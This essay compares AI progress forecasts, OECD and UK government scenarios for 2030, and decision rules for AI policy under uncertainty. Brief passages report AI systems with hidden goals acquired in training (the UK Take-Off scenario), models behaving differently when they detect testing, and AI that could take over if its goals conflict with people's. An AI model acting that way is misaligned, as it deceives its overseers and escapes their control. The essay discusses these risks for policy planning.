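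| Measure | Forecast in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 85% in mid-2025 | 80.9% for 2025 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% for 2025 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 85% in early 2026 | 82% for 2025 |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 for 2025 |
| AI companies' revenue during 2025 | Triples | Nearly five times as high for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together |
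| Leading company's revenue in 2026 | $35 billion | Anthropic made $33.2 billion by the end of September |

The technical forecasts were somewhat too high and the commercial ones too low. The American military also signed large contracts with AI companies in 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. A more serious error, which the AI Futures Project admitted in a comment on its own grading, was overestimating how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. By late 2025, AI was helping about as much as the project had thought it was at the start of the year. The project had published the scenario before METR found that AI tools could slow experienced programmers down. This error matters more than missing a benchmark score by a few points, because a forecast of compounding progress depends heavily on its starting point.

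Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer numerical predictions, so their view is harder to score. Asked what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and data on jobs and output fit that so far. The general assistant that would have changed Narayanan's mind has only partly arrived. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a failure rate few people would accept in an assistant handling their errands. But the model also worked out unfamiliar games without instructions, which looks like the flexible learning Cotra had asked about. It is not yet known whether this ability carries over to an unfamiliar workplace.

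"AI as Normal Technology" makes a prediction about persuasion that is especially hard to test. It argues that getting someone to accept a claim, or to give a small bonus to charity, shows little about whether AI could make people act against their own interests. That distinction is reasonable, but few ethics committees would approve the experiment needed to settle the question.

The two groups' joint predictions have had mixed results. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with one of the two harnesses ARC Prize used. They also thought AI might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's mathematical results already cast doubt on that. Whether those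 results count depends on how much the company's researchers contributed and whether a proof is a scientific discovery.

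## Government scenarios from the OECD and the United Kingdom

Governments have to plan before this dispute is settled, because a college or power station they approve now will still be in use in 2030. Two public bodies have written scenarios for that year to help officials plan. Those from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly wealthy countries, focus on what AI will be able to do. Those from Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, also cover who controls AI, how widely people use it and what happens to jobs.

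### The OECD's four paths to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths that AI could take. The researchers reviewed existing research, interviewed nine experts and extended past trends, using information available up to October 2025. The report is a working paper, so its conclusions are not the OECD's official position.

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025. They have broad knowledge and do short, clearly defined tasks well, but they still make things up and become incoherent during long tasks. Firms continue to find new uses for them. "Progress Slows" leads to a useful assistant that can operate a computer and interact with other people in a limited way, as long as someone defines the task. In "Progress Continues", AI completes professional projects that would take a person about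 a month, if the work is entirely digital. In "Progress Accelerates", AI equals or surpasses people in most or all mental abilities and can revise its own plans as circumstances change, though robots still lag behind people in most physical jobs.

Each path has a historical precedent. Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960, but their speed then levelled off at about 500 knots because air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the easy ones. Computer chips doubled in power about every two years for five decades. The cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster as new methods replaced old ones. These precedents make all four paths plausible, but they don't show which one AI will follow.

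The next table gives the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes more than half the time in mid-2030.

| Path | Software task | Task using a computer | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Give detailed instructions and context, and check the results |
| Progress Slows | 2 days | 3 hours | Define tasks and review important decisions |
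| Progress Continues | 24 days | More than a month | Set goals and limits |
| Progress Accelerates | More than a month | More than a month | Work with AI where it needs them |

Hobbs and colleagues took these figures from METR's trends. The stalled path doubles the 2025 task length once and then stops. The slower path makes each doubling take 30% longer than the last, and the fastest makes each one 10% quicker. The third path keeps the existing rate, which for software was one doubling every seven months. Four hours on the stalled path implies a starting point of about two hours, and there are about 57 months from autumn 2025 to mid-2030:

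2 hours × 2^(57/7) ≈ 565 hours

That matches 24 days only if a day means 24 hours of work. A "24-day" project would then take one person about 14 weeks working full-time, and a "two-day" task would take more than a working week.

AI has already passed the lowest of these figures. In the month the OECD published the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, three times the 2030 figure in "Progress Stalls". GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon in September was 40 hours, close to the 48 hours that the slower path reaches nearly four years later. But these time horizons cover only software, one of the paper's seven kinds of task, and progress could still halt, though at a higher level than "Progress Stalls" describes.

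### Nine abilities and the narrow tool

Hobbs and colleagues also score each path on nine abilities, using a scale the OECD developed with AI researchers and psychologists. A score of 5 means roughly human level. The abilities include metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and know the limits of one's knowledge, and robotic intelligence, which is the ability to act independently in natural surroundings.

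| Ability | Late 2024, and if progress stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
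| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Separate scores let a ministry focus on the abilities that matter to it. Physical manipulation stays at 2 whether progress stalls or slows, so officials deciding how many staff care homes will need to lift and wash residents could plan the same way for both scenarios. But the scores for 2030 are hypothetical, and the starting scores were already a year old when the scenarios began, a year in which reasoning models had improved a good deal.

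Each path also has two variations in which some abilities advance further than others. "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variation on the stalled path, is the closest official match to the "very effective chatbots" outcome. Only the problem-solving score rises in this variation, as AI gets better at mathematics, programming and a few specialised jobs, such as supporting medical diagnoses or designing materials. These skills do not carry over to other work, and a person has to link tasks together to reach a larger goal because AI cannot.

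The match is only in ability, since a narrow tool that designed valuable new materials could have large effects on the economy. In the other variation on the stalled path, "Simple AI Agents", AI gets better at monitoring its own work and can do simple computer tasks on its own. By late 2026 AI had made both kinds of progress, so neither variation describes it well.

Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the paths or variations, including one that ends in superintelligence. The experts they interviewed, however, expected 2030 to match the two middle paths, although all of them considered a wide range plausible. Some could imagine a halt and some AI that surpasses people, while others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades.

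The four scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cover the same range, but that is weak confirmation, because the report's writers contributed to the OECD's paper.

### How the British office chose its scenarios

The Government Office for Science first wrote scenarios for the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes morphological analysis, a method that tests how several uncertain factors could combine. Officials consulted more than 70 experts and began with 27 factors, which they grouped into five "critical uncertainties": capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and the geopolitical context. They described two opposite extremes for each uncertainty, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

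They then compared every extreme with every other and dropped combinations containing pairs that made no sense together. If they had decided, for example, that very limited AI could not also be very widely used, they would have removed eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five most varied and interesting, so a scenario's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely it is.

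The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. Officials wrote it with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They treated job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, because a firm can use AI heavily without replacing its staff, which brought the total to six. They also sorted the scenarios into three capability paths, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off.

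Both sets of scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. The Government Office for Science acknowledged in the first set that a government was unlikely to do nothing until 2030. The scenarios therefore tend to look worse than a likely future. The first set deliberately contained no largely favourable scenario, and the second added one for balance.

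### Five versions of Britain in 2030

The update scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. A high score for security or cooperation is favorable, but a high score for job losses means AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
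| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios. It writes nearly all computer code and does clearly defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant, but people remain better at open-ended work. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition keep firms from giving AI much freedom, and a market crash in 2028 slows growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession in Britain. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. Firms adapt them cheaply and growth picks up, but criminals and hostile states use them too, and attacks generally outpace defences. Chinese systems become the standard outside America and Europe.

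Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of AI, which matches an average person at most mental tasks. In the first, a shortage of computing capacity and a preference for human involvement keep people at work, unemployment stays stable, and wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. In the second, most firms automate the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Two American companies control the leading systems. British growth falls even though firms become more productive, because profits go abroad and people without wages spend less.

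So the same AI leads to a boom in one scenario and something close to a recession in the other. Even the boom is fairly modest. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, which is close to what American economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expect if AI progress is moderate.

In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks from 2029, and America and China race to develop it. The economy grows as it did after the Second World War, while unemployment rises above recession levels. People have put the leading system in charge of critical infrastructure without realising that it acquired hidden goals during training.

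### How far the floor rose

The lowest scenarios of 2023 and 2026 both score 1 for capability, but that score now stands for much more capable AI.

| | AI Disappoints (2023) | Slow Burn (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 1 | 1 |
| What a score of 1 means | Gradual improvement, and systems that only respond to requests under human oversight | Systems that automate many digital tasks but struggle with longer, open-ended ones |
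| Access | 1 | 3 |
| Safety or security | 4 | 4 |
| Use or adoption | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 3 |

The meaning of a 1 in 2023 comes very close to the "very effective chatbots" outcome. Less than three years later, no British scenario contained AI that limited. The Government Office for Science explains that AI is now unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could still find new uses for existing systems if progress slowed. The adoption score fell from 2 to 1 even though far more people now use AI, since a 1 in the update means the lowest level still plausible for 2030 and includes widespread use. (The office's own list of changes gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.)

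In the Slow Burn scenario, AI's economic effect is still modest. AI spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early twentieth century, and its long-term effect could resemble that of computers and communications technology in the 1990s. The low end of the scenarios has risen much more clearly for AI's capabilities than for its economic effects.

Even Slow Burn, the new slowest scenario, may underestimate progress. In it, progress slows only after 2028, and AI in 2030 can do programming jobs that take an experienced person days. But if METR's time horizon doubled every 207 days from February 2026, close to the slowest trend considered earlier, it would reach about three working weeks by the start of 2028. Slow Burn's description of AI in 2030 therefore fits better with a slowdown that begins almost at once.

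The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, assumes less progress in its lowest scenario. In that scenario, called Plateau, *The future of AI* describes progress that has largely levelled off by late 2026 as companies run short of good data and investors lose interest. In 2027 the fictional market leader makes one last attempt, with five times as much compute as any public model before it. If the attempt fails, AI shares collapse, but tens of millions of people go on using coding assistants and digital companions. By 2029 most people regard AI as just another tool.

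If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a comparable model for anyone to download. A group of researchers breaks through its safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm small firms and local governments.

The timetable was wrong, since progress did not level off in late 2026. The branching story is still useful because it shows how a government that relaxed its defences during a plateau could be caught off guard by one successful training run. The British office likewise warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. CFG also regards "non-disruptive" futures as unlikely, because widespread use of existing AI would be enough to change how people work.

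### A retraining scheme in three futures

Officials can use the scenarios to work backwards from a future they want, or to examine how an unexpected shock would affect their plans. The most practical use is a stress test, which checks one policy against several scenarios to find where it fails and how to strengthen it.

Suppose Britain pays for 100,000 retraining places a year, at £10,000 each, for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The courses last a year and mostly prepare people for other office jobs. This example is not one of the office's own tests. The scheme and the numbers of lost jobs are hypothetical, but the conditions come from the scenarios.

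| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers who lose their jobs in a year | 50,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Workers who need a place | 50,000 | 500,000, if half find new jobs | 1 million, if half find new jobs |
| Share the scheme can take | All | 20% | 10% |
| Cost of taking everyone | £0.5 billion | £5 billion | £10 billion |

In Slow Burn the scheme works, though half its places stay empty. Most of the people who need it are junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy, and plenty of other office work remains. But few new jobs appear in checking AI systems or helping firms adopt them, so a college that trained everyone for those jobs would disappoint its students even in this scenario.

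In the Transformation Economy scenario, the scheme is far too small and teaches the wrong skills, because AI can now do most of the office jobs its students are training for. New jobs need manual skill, physical presence or human contact. The change also comes suddenly, in 2029, when students may be halfway through a course. Income tax receipts fall as welfare costs rise, which leaves the government less money for training places when the most are needed.

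In the Take-Off scenario, retraining would be only a small part of the solution. Most people can no longer contribute much through mental work, and physical jobs are less secure too because robots can handle complex work in many industries. The economy is growing fast enough to support these people, but the gains go mainly to those who own assets, so a government that relied on taxing wages would struggle to fund that support. Retraining also wouldn't help with an AI system that has hidden goals.

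The test suggests changes to the policy that would do little harm in Slow Burn and help a lot in the other two scenarios. Courses could be shorter and include care work and construction. Colleges could agree in advance how to add places quickly, and taxes on profits as well as wages could fund the training. However, the test cannot show how the policy would change the scenario itself. Growth in the Transformation Economy is weak partly because people without wages spend less, so generous payments to trainees might improve that scenario.

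Britain's health ministry adapted the scenarios for health and social care. Because it treated highly capable AI as a baseline, it used Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out both scenarios in which progress slows. This is understandable, since the ministry wanted to know how the health system would use advanced AI. But it means the exercise could not show what happens if hospitals hire fewer staff because they expect AI that then arrives late or works badly.

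### Scenarios without probabilities

Neither body states how likely its scenarios are. Hobbs and colleagues think the uncertainty makes likelihoods too hard to assign. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its study's scope. It considers scenarios a tool for "deep uncertainty", where people do not know the full range of outcomes and cannot resolve the uncertainty by calculating probabilities.

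Planners can fairly object that they need some way to weigh the scenarios. Suppose a £1 billion safeguard would prevent £20 billion of damage in Take-Off and do nothing in any other future. It would pay for itself on average only if Take-Off is more than 5% likely, so a finance minister who hears only that Take-Off is "plausible" cannot tell whether the safeguard is worth buying.

People still assign probabilities to scenarios when the reports give none. The health ministry in effect gave the slow scenarios no weight in its exercise. Other readers may treat every scenario as equally likely. They would then give a stall a 25% chance based on the OECD's paper and no chance based on the British one, only because the two bodies wrote different sets of scenarios.

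The usual reply is that probabilities would give a false impression of precision, which is convincing for the detailed stories. If a scenario has six independent features and each is 60% likely, the chance that all six occur is about 5%, and the British scenarios contain dozens of details. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The confusion over LEAP's 23% shows how easily people misread even a carefully collected figure.

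The reply is much weaker for broad paths such as "progress slows", because there are only a few of them and they barely overlap. Forecasters already estimate the chances of similar outcomes. The OECD could have asked its nine experts for rough probability ranges and published the answers, including any disagreement.

In 2023 Anton Korinek, an economist who later worked on Anthropic's scenarios and is an outside adviser to the British office, described three possible futures. In the first, AI remains an ordinary kind of automation. In the second, AGI arrives within 20 years, and in the third, within five. He gave only a rough minimum probability, saying each was more than 10% likely. If the three cover every possibility, none can be more than 80% likely. These bounds are too loose for a government to use in dividing its budget, but a 10% minimum for Take-Off would be enough to justify the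 £1 billion safeguard.

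## Choosing policies when forecasts disagree

A £1 billion safeguard can be worth buying on average and still be wasted money in most futures. One finance minister may buy it only if the average is favourable, while another, who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcome, might buy it even if the average is unfavourable. Decision theorists have turned such attitudes into rules, which can favour different policies even when everyone agrees on the facts.

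### An invented example

Suppose a government has three options for AI policy. It can wait until the effects are clear. It can build capacity, which means monitoring AI companies, requiring them to report tests and accidents, and preparing emergency powers. Or it can immediately restrict which systems companies may develop. The losses in the table are invented, and they combine the harm AI does, the cost of the policy and any benefits the country misses because of the policy.

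| Policy | Modest world | Steady world | Rapid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 3 | 8 | 40 |
| Restrict now | 20 | 12 | 25 |

The best-known rule is to choose the policy with the lowest expected loss, the average over all the worlds weighted by how likely each one is. The weights here are 39%, 47% and 14%, the average chances that economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave to slow, moderate and rapid progress. For building capacity:

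0.39 × 3 + 0.47 × 8 + 0.14 × 40 ≈ 10.5

A planner who distrusts these weights can ignore them and choose either the policy whose worst loss is smallest or the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given world is how much more it loses than the best policy for that world. In the rapid world, building capacity loses 40 and restricting, the best policy there, loses 25, so building capacity has a regret of 15.

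| Policy | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 23.4 | 100 | 75 |
| Build capacity | 10.5 | 40 | 15 |
| Restrict now | 16.9 | 25 | 20 |

Building capacity does best on expected loss and on regret, but restricting has the smallest worst loss. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, finds that decisions based on the worst case are often too conservative. In this example, if restricting lost 24 in both the modest and the steady world, it would do very badly in most futures, but its worst loss would still be only 25, so a worst-case rule would still choose it.

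Regret has its own weakness, because it depends on which other policies are available. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt to AI development, with losses of 30, 30 and 0. The halt reduces the lowest possible loss in the rapid world to 0, which raises the largest regret of building capacity to 40 but that of restricting only to 25. The halt's own largest regret is 30, so restricting becomes the best choice by this rule, although nothing about restricting or building capacity has changed. A campaign group could change a government's decision just by getting an extreme proposal onto the agenda.

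Expected loss avoids that problem but needs probabilities, which people dispute. If the modest and steady worlds keep the same proportions and the rapid world has probability q, the expected losses are:

building capacity: 5.7 × (1 − q) + 40 × q

restricting: 15.6 × (1 − q) + 25 × q

Restricting has the lower expected loss once q passes about 40%. Two people who put the probability of the rapid world at 10% and 30% could therefore disagree about AI's future and still agree on what to do. Waiting makes sense only for someone nearly certain of a modest world. Even if the steady world were impossible, the modest one would have to be more than 20 times as likely as the rapid one for waiting to make sense.

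### What people would change in the table

People who disagree about AI policy would assign different losses. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that limiting access to powerful AI makes society more fragile, would assign restriction a higher loss in a normal world. If the loss from restricting were 40 in the modest world and 25 in the steady one, the rapid world would have to be about 63% likely before restricting had a lower expected loss than building capacity.

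Those who fear that people could lose control of AI would assign higher losses to doing too little in a rapid world. If building capacity lost 400 there and waiting lost 1,000, restricting would have the lowest expected loss if the rapid world was more than 2.6% likely. At the economists' 14%, restricting becomes the better choice once building capacity loses about 86 in the rapid world.

People also disagree about whether restriction works at all. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, doubt that limits in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. If restricting still left a loss of more than 40 in the rapid world, building capacity would be better in all three worlds, and no sensible rule would favour restricting. Supporters of "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development, think it could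 allow time to improve security in biological laboratories and methods of controlling AI. Noahpinion, an economics blog, notes that the big AI companies promote the idea themselves. If the supporters are right, the loss from restricting in a rapid world could be well below 25. Evidence on whether other countries would join a slowdown may therefore matter as much as a better forecast of how fast AI will improve.

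### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to choose AI policies without knowing which forecast is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that are ineffective or harmful and then find them hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious dangers.

Part of the delay is scientific, because models are hard to test. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm and sympathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A regulator who saw only the benchmark results would have missed the problem. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being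 tested.

Companies hold much of the existing evidence. They know what went into the training data and what went wrong in their tests, and some use systems internally that are more capable than anything they sell. A company that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. It also has less reason to look for harm that other people would suffer. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to write and put into effect.

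Waiting does little to solve any of this, because someone has to run the tests, collect the accident reports and get access to companies' data. Part of what a government gains by building capacity is this information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, asks governments to set up reporting systems that make the leading developers produce evidence.

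The value of that information depends on what the government would do with it. In the invented example, a government that knew its future for certain would wait in the modest world, build capacity in the steady one and restrict in the rapid one, and its expected loss would be 7.3. Switching from waiting to building capacity reduces expected loss by 13 points, and knowing the future reduces it by only about 3 more, so a government can get most of the benefit before anyone has settled the argument about timelines.

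### Keeping options open

The table treats policy as a one-time choice, but governments can change course. Planners who want to keep options open prefer policies that are easy to reverse or extend, and they fund anything that would improve later choices.

Winter and Bullock recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and build strong institutions, with good information and flexible legal powers, in case they need to regulate later. They assume that AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody yet knows what its risks or benefits would be. Governments would have to start early, because hiring scarce experts, arranging secure tests and writing suitable legal powers can take years.

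Their case against detailed early rules is historical. In 1992 the United States passed a law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once. They think America's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks much better in hindsight. They chose these examples to support their case, and a critic could answer with cases in which governments acted too late. But the taping law shows how a rule tied to one kind of machine can fail when the technology changes.

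Keeping options open works only if the government eventually uses them. The figure of 40 for building capacity in the rapid world depends on this. Suppose a timely warning lets ministers impose restrictions that work as well as early ones. They then lose 25, plus the 3 they spent on capacity. If the warning comes too late, or they ignore it, they lose 103. With w as the chance that the warning works:

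loss in the rapid world = 28 × w + 103 × (1 − w)

The result is 40 only if w is 84%, which is optimistic for most governments. If w is 50%, building capacity still has a lower expected loss than restricting (14.1 against 16.9), but its largest regret is twice as high. If w is below about 23%, restricting is better on expected loss too. Someone who expects governments to respond slowly therefore has a good reason to want restrictions earlier, even if they don't expect AI to advance faster.

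### How sure a government should be

In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, the policy analyst Dean Ball argues that a costly policy requires more confidence than a private decision does. Ball was the main staff writer of the American government's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. He wrote the essay in September 2025, before he had an interest in the outcome through his job building a policy team at OpenAI, which The Cognitive Revolution covers in *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

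Ball distinguished "really good LLMs" (better versions of the language models of 2025) from future systems that could pursue goals over long periods and retain what they learn from experience. He thought existing laws and institutions could adapt to better language models, while the future systems might require society to rethink almost everything. He guessed that these systems would first appear between 2029 and 2035, though he would not have been at all surprised if they took much longer. He was willing to let that guess influence his own life, but not to impose large burdens on millions of people because of it.

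Ball's reason is that regulation is hard to undo. A law fixes in place the assumptions its drafters held at the time, and those assumptions are often wrong in ways nobody noticed. SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, relied on training compute thresholds that Ball thinks were out of date before the governor vetoed the bill.

He opposed that bill because models could not yet reflect on their work, catch mistakes and try another approach, and he publicly promised to change his position if they learned to. OpenAI's o1 convinced him that they had, and a year later he supported the bill's successor. Saying in advance what evidence would change your position, and acting on it when it appears, is a good way to handle uncertainty.

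For the present, Ball favours "no regrets" policies, which are useful however AI develops. This standard is stricter than the regret rule, despite the similar name. In the invented example, building capacity has the lowest maximum regret, yet it still wastes 3 in the modest world and falls 15 short of the best policy in the rapid one. A government that accepted only policies without any regret would adopt none of the three.

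Ball's case for waiting is more convincing for restrictions than for building capacity, which would do much less harm if AI stayed modest. A reader of his essay made a related objection. Waiting can also limit a country's later choices. Ball himself expects the politics of AI to become cruder and more populist, so a sensible law that could pass today might fail in a few years. The abilities he was waiting for have also partly arrived. By late 2026, agents could finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and better software for storing a model's reasoning had made up for some of its inability to learn. By his own standard, governments now have more reason to act than when he wrote.

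### A portfolio for early and late dates

Toby Ord's Forethought essay *Broad Timelines* starts with the dates rather than the policies. He argues that people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and spread their own forecasts over a wide range of dates. Well-informed people disagree, so anyone confident in a narrow range must believe that equally careful colleagues have almost no chance of being right. Many of those colleagues, including Kokotajlo, have wide ranges themselves.

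Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to 100 years.

Ord warns governments about two mistakes. The first is to treat uncertainty among experts as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. The second is to wait until the uncertainty clears. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until the changes have begun, when only crude and hurried responses will be left.

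The early arrival of powerful AI deserves more attention than its probability alone suggests, because the world would be least prepared for it. Few people are preparing now, so each extra person or pound can achieve more. But nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and a late arrival would leave time for slower projects with large benefits. Ord therefore recommends a portfolio of projects that hedges against early arrival and also uses the extra time if AI comes late.

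A simple calculation shows how such a portfolio might look. Suppose each doubling of spending on a given future brings the same additional benefit, and that this benefit is k times as large for early arrival as for late arrival. If early arrival has probability p, the best share of the budget to spend on it is:

share = p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

Ord gives about a 20% chance of arrival in the next five years. If preparing for early arrival is three times as valuable as preparing for later arrival, it should get 43% of the money, more than double the probability of early arrival. The rest should go to preparing for later arrival, which is four times as likely. The factor of three is invented, and a planner who thought early preparation was mostly hopeless might choose a number below one.

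The possibility that powerful AI arrives soon reduces the value of long projects less than people tend to assume. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. A 20% chance that it comes too late reduces its expected value by 20%. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. His examples include founding a research field and rising through a large organisation. Training a generation of technically skilled inspectors would be a similar project for a government.

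If powerful AI arrives late, it will also arrive in a different world. By 2035 today's leading companies may have failed in a crash. American limits on chip exports, originally meant to hold China back, may have pushed it to build a stronger chip industry of its own. Mass unemployment could have made the public much more willing to accept strict rules. A plan designed around today's companies and politicians might be useless by then, and a proposal that cannot pass now might be popular.

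Ord believes that governments and the wider public do too little to prepare for powerful AI arriving early, and that people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. An accident-reporting system built in a hurry for 2028 would still be useful in 2038, but a ten-year training programme would do almost nothing for 2028. That favours the early work somewhat, unless the hurry itself does harm, as it could if a company used the prospect of early AI as a reason to race ahead of its rivals.

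### Decisions without agreed probabilities

Engineers and planners have faced the same deep uncertainty with rivers, coastlines and power systems. RAND's *Expert Insights* describes robust decision making, a method the American research organisation uses for such problems, including when people disagree about the probabilities. A robust policy does acceptably well across the futures a planner considers, though it may not be the best in any of them.

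The planner begins with a proposed policy instead of a forecast. A computer model then simulates the policy thousands or millions of times under different assumptions. Algorithms search the results for conditions in which the policy fails, and the planner revises the policy to handle them and tests it again. Lempert, a RAND researcher who helped develop the method, gives the example of Sacramento's 2016 transport plan. The regional council wanted to make travel easier and fairer while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases, and the analysis looked for futures in which the plan would fall short.

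This is a larger version of the stress tests that the British office recommends. People who disagree about the future can find out which of their disagreements would change the decision before they argue about the forecasts themselves, as with the 40% threshold in the invented example. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, wants the public and decision-makers to take part because he thinks confident predictions can damage trust when events surprise the experts.

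*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes applying this approach to AI, as a remedy for plans that depend on one set of assumptions. Such plans tend to end in gridlock when people cannot agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence when the assumptions are wrong. Companies' safety policies cover reasonably well when one company may release a model, but they contain little about how several companies and governments would handle a crisis together.

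Nobody has a trusted model of how AI policy works, which is a serious obstacle to this method. A planner can simulate a flood barrier with well-tested physics, but no comparable model shows how a licence requirement in one country would affect research in another. The results of a million runs of a poor model would mainly reflect the opinions of whoever built it. The method can still show which of those opinions matter, but it doesn't provide evidence that they are right.

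The method often comes with a rule called "robust satisficing", which favours the policy that is good enough across the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) compare several ways of stating the rule and the reasons for adopting it. In the invented example, the policy it favours depends on what counts as good enough. If people will accept a loss of up to 10, building capacity is acceptable in two worlds, waiting in one and restricting in none. If they will accept 25, restricting is acceptable in all three worlds, while building capacity and waiting are each acceptable in only two. The rule avoids a dispute about probabilities, but people still have to decide how much harm they can tolerate.

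### Whether "robust" means doing little

A government could use robustness as an excuse to avoid hard choices. It could set up a committee and a reporting form, claim that these amount to capacity, and postpone everything else. It could also leave inconvenient futures out of the analysis. If it left out the rapid world, the largest regret from waiting would fall from 75 to 12, which is less than the largest regret from restricting.

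Research on climate policy shows that a robust policy can also be ambitious. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about the economy, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 models. They found the best policy for each model, then tested every policy in all 100 models. The policy with the lowest maximum regret ended net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A policy chosen by averaging results across the models, weighted equally, took nearly 30 years longer.

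The faster policy did better because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and 15 times as much in the worst cases. The policy with the lowest average regret also reached zero in 2050, so the result did not depend on focusing on the worst case. However, it relied heavily on models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth.

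A robust AI policy could be strict if doing too little would cause much larger or more permanent losses than doing too much. People who fear losing control of AI think it clearly would. But overregulation can also do lasting harm. Winter and Bullock point to nuclear power, where they think excessive rules have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. Climate economists can compare many published estimates of damage, but the size of the losses from too much or too little AI regulation is mostly a matter of judgement.

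### Whether a small chance can justify anything

The opposite worry is that an enormous imagined loss can justify any policy, however unlikely the disaster. In the invented example, if building capacity lost a million in the rapid world and restricting still lost 25, a one-in-100,000 chance of that world would favour restricting. No forecaster can reliably tell one in 100,000 from one in a million. In the FRI survey on human extinction, just changing the answer format moved the median from 5% to one in 15 million.

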